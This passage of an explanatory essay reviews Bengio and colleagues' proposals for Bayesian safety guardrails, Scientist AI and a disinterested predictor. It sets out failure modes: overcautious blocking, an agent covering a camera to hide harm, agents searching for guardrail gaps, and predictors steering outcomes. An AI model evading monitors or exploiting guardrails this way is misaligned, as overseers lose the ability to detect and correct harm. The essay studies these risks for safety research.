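| Credible set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher at first, but early deaths reduce it when the limit is 10% |
| Largest posterior × harm | Few | Low |

Even perfect knowledge of the risk didn't prevent deaths when the limit was 10% per action, because an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying. The limit has to depend on how many actions the agent will take.

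With α in the middle of its range, the credible set performed much like the posterior average, and sometimes led to both more deaths and less reward. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the credible set at those settings. However, the test favored the average, because the researchers drew the hidden list from the same distribution the agent used as its prior.

The guarantee didn't apply at those settings either. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α below 0.00005. In a separate test with an agent that chose arms at random, the credible set's estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theory promised. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The good overall record came from the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

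### A mentor for an overcautious agent

A theory that wrongly predicts harm can be hard to disprove. If it fits all the data and predicts disaster from an action nobody has tried, a cautious guardrail blocks the action, so nobody gets the evidence that would refute the theory. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest a remedy from Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent judges a plan by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible model of the world predicts. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person, and learn from what happens.

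In the four-theory example, suppose the mentor takes the disputed action once and no harm follows. That outcome had only a 10% chance under theory D, so D's posterior falls from 5% to 0.6%. With α = 0.01, D leaves the credible set and the estimated risk falls from 90% to 40%. After five harmless demonstrations, C leaves too, and the estimated risk falls to 2%. A guardrail with a limit of 10% then allows the action without a change to its rule.

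The mentor only helps if they know something the agent doesn't. For example, a doctor may know that a drug combination is safe, and can prescribe it without the risk the agent feared. If the mentor is also guessing, the demonstration is as dangerous as the agent's own experiment would have been. The agent may also stay too cautious about actions the mentor never takes, unless its theories connect them with actions it has watched.

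### Scientist AI

The bounds require a posterior over theories of the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to provide one, called Scientist AI. Its world model generates cause-and-effect theories that explain the data, and its inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. The prior favors short theories, halving a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to state it. Computing the average over every theory is infeasible, so a neural network learns to approximate it.

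Scientist AI is meant to understand the world without acting in it. According to the paper, dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would output only probabilities and have no goals. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder for a hidden long-term plan to develop.

A Bayesian guardrail would generate plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates the rule, and block the action if that probability is too high. For example, a hospital might forbid its software from disclosing patient records without specifying whether this includes summaries with the names removed. Because a system that committed to one reading could be confidently wrong, the guardrail can assign some posterior probability to each until there is evidence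 for one of them.

The proposal isn't consistent about how to combine the interpretations. Bengio and colleagues sometimes refer to the expected probability of harm, but elsewhere they would block an action if any reasonable interpretation makes harm plausible. These rules can conflict, as in the four-theory example, where a 10% limit on the average probability would allow the action but the same limit on the worst case would block it.

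The short-term plan is to adapt existing language models by training them to produce short explanations that support an estimate of risk. The long-term plan is to train the whole system from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may have picked up human drives such as self-preservation. The proposal also requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

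### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. If its developers rewarded it for forecasts that came true, it could improve its record by making events more predictable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a formal argument for how to avoid this.

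The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its training loss is zero only if all its answers match the Bayesian posterior. No part of training may reward or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers, so developers may not release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best. They may add later observations to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary evidence.

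The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. Suppose publishing a probability q of a fuel shortage causes panic buying, which makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.5q. Publishing a forecast of 30% would raise the true probability to 45%, so the forecast would be wrong. Only a forecast of 60% would still be correct after publication. If several forecasts would remain correct, a separate program chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as choosing the one with the lowest risk of harm.

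The data also need preparation to separate claims from facts. For example, a website's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would enter the data as "this website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward". Whether the claim is true is a separate unknown, which the predictor must estimate from everything else it has learned. Only direct measurements, the output of programs and proven statements enter as facts. This is meant to make the predictor treat a threat or a lie in its data as evidence about whoever wrote it, rather than as behavior to imitate.

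The paper also defines mathematically what it means for a predictor to be indifferent to outcomes. In one example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. Swapping up and down doesn't change the prior, so an indifferent predictor must treat mirror-image situations alike. It can't steer the number toward 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer just as hard toward −5. It could still steer toward 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is indifferent in this sense. A trained network only approximates the posterior, so they need a further argument about what training is likely to produce.

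### What the 2026 theorem proves

The predictor also acts as a guardrail on its own answers. It withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with staying silent. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. Going from a 1% to a 2% risk raises the log-odds by 0.70, while going from 50% to 51% raises them by only 0.04.

A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers over the whole deployment, after this check, raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. The theorem limits the chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any given step:

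P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To define R and C, Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into narrow bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share in any band. Within each band, the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous is therefore at most C × R. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is also a billion, the bound is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

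The proof assumes that a finite C exists, and the case for small values of C and R is informal. The argument is that a predictor could do serious harm only by making many errors that all support the same plan. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Training also never rewards harm, so it does not directly favor the rare predictors that make this combination of errors.

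The paper presents the calculation as an illustration. The result is so small because the calculation assumes that errors are independent, which the theorem does not assume. One flaw in how the predictor handles a certain kind of message could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in a million had such a flaw, R would be at least about 10⁻⁶. Similarly, adding more reward models to an ensemble didn't remove the errors they shared.

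Neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none. The most important bands, where a well-trained predictor would end up, would also be hard to sample because random networks almost never have a low loss.

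The second assumption is that the guardrail keeps the guarded answers from adding too much risk over the whole deployment. This is necessary even with the exact posterior, and a limit on each answer doesn't ensure it. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the increases added up, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would become 69%. The designers would have to set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the answers, and the paper leaves the details to future work.

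Readers who doubt the claims about C can rely on a simpler result that doesn't use it. As computing power grows and the predictor approaches the posterior, the risk from the predictor's guarded answers approaches the risk from the posterior's guarded answers. This result doesn't cover predictors partway through training, and it still needs the assumption about the guardrail.

### Safe according to the posterior

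All of these results measure danger by the posterior rather than by what would really happen. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, the posterior gives it a low risk, and a predictor that approves its use counts as safe even if it is toxic. More computing power brings the predictor closer to the posterior, but correcting the posterior itself requires better data or a better prior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and also exclude harm from honest mistakes and from people who misuse accurate answers.

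The 2024 bounds offer a stronger guarantee than the 2026 guardrail because they limit the true probability of harm, provided that the true theory has nonzero prior probability. The guardrail is also less cautious, because it uses the predictor's own probability of harm, which approximates the posterior average. In the four-theory example, it would use 9.6%.

### If no theory is true

The 2024 bounds fail if the true theory has a prior of zero. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and two theories that are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. One might put the chance of heads at 60% and the other at 40%. Each toss then multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favor of one theory or the other. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1 for one of the false theories. With more tosses, the other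 theory eventually becomes more probable, and the two keep switching places forever. A credible set would usually contain only the theory that is more probable at the time.

Scientist AI addresses this by allowing theories of any length, written in ordinary language, mathematics or code, so that every known scientific model has some prior probability. This makes the true theory more likely to be included, but the guarantee harder to use. If the true theory takes 100 bits to state, about as much information as 21 random letters, its prior is around 10⁻³⁰. For 95% confidence, α must then be below 4 × 10⁻³², and the credible set can include many far-fetched theories that predict harm from almost anything. The 2024 paper expresses hope for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, but doesn't provide any.

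### Finding the theories that predict harm

Even if the true theory has enough prior probability, the guardrail still has to find it. Random draws from the posterior easily miss theories with low probability, as they could miss the washed-out bridge in the delivery robot's case. For a theory near the cut-off that the bandit needed for 95% confidence, the guardrail would need about 60,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the credible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

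Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to propose theories that are both plausible and alarming, which would be quicker than waiting to come across one by chance. The 2025 proposal adds that the system should start with every theory human scientists have already proposed. The researchers compare the search to looking for all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter, and concede that it can always miss one. They would also put a margin of error on each estimate, but a margin based on the theories already found may not cover a danger that appears only in a theory the search has missed.

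### Harm that nobody records

A guardrail learns about harm from records, which can be wrong. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm happened, and another predicts whether the system recorded any. While the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, and more data can't distinguish them. If an agent covers a camera and then breaks something, the record shows no harm. The guardrail treats this as evidence for the theory about records, so it shifts toward predicting recorded harm instead of actual harm.

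The credible set offers some protection until this first happens, but may offer none afterward. Suppose the theory about records is 10 bits shorter, which makes it 1,024 times as probable, and covering the camera is harmful only under the theory about real harm. The posterior average risk of covering the camera is then about 0.1%. A credible set with α below 0.0009 contains both theories, so its estimate is 100% and the guardrail blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues show that the probability of both theories staying in the set for as long as the records are accurate approaches 1 as α approaches zero.

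### An agent that looks for gaps

A guardrail that rarely makes mistakes can still fail against an agent that searches for them, just as an agent choosing among 1,000 plans can settle on one whose value its model overestimates. The agent doesn't need to intend this, because training that rewards it for completing tasks will also favor whatever the guardrail lets through. The 2024 paper ends its list of open problems with this problem.

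Bengio and colleagues suggest that when a request looks suspicious, the guardrail could spend more time generating explanations of what might go wrong. They also say it should reject questions with contradictory or extremely unlikely premises. The probability of anything given an impossible event is undefined, so training doesn't determine the answer, and an agent could exploit whatever answer the network happens to give. The way the 2026 design prepares data may also help, because it represents an instruction hidden in a document only as something that somebody wrote. However, the 2026 paper's theorem doesn't cover deliberately hostile questions.

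The network could also contain knowledge that it never expresses. Bengio and colleagues require it to support its estimates with explicit statements whose probabilities must be consistent with one another, so that a false explanation should increase the training loss. They accept that this is only a partial solution, since some of what the network has learned may be impossible to put into words. A user could also turn even an honest predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then taking that action.

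### What exists so far

The exploding bandit is the only experiment in the three papers, and its code is public. The agent had only 1,024 theories to consider, so it could calculate its posterior exactly. The 2025 paper is a research plan. It cites earlier work in which neural networks learned to sample causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability, but only for specialized problems with short theories. According to the paper, nobody has shown how to scale this up.

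The 2026 paper specifies what the data preparation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and it reports no trained predictor. Its argument that the predictor would be accurate partly assumes what a working system would have to demonstrate. For example, it proves that the predictor will rarely be confident where the posterior is not, but the proof assumes that training converges to the posterior. As a first test, Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing language model with their objective and specially prepared data. This could show whether the method makes answers more accurate and less deceptive, although the finished system is not meant to start from an existing language model.
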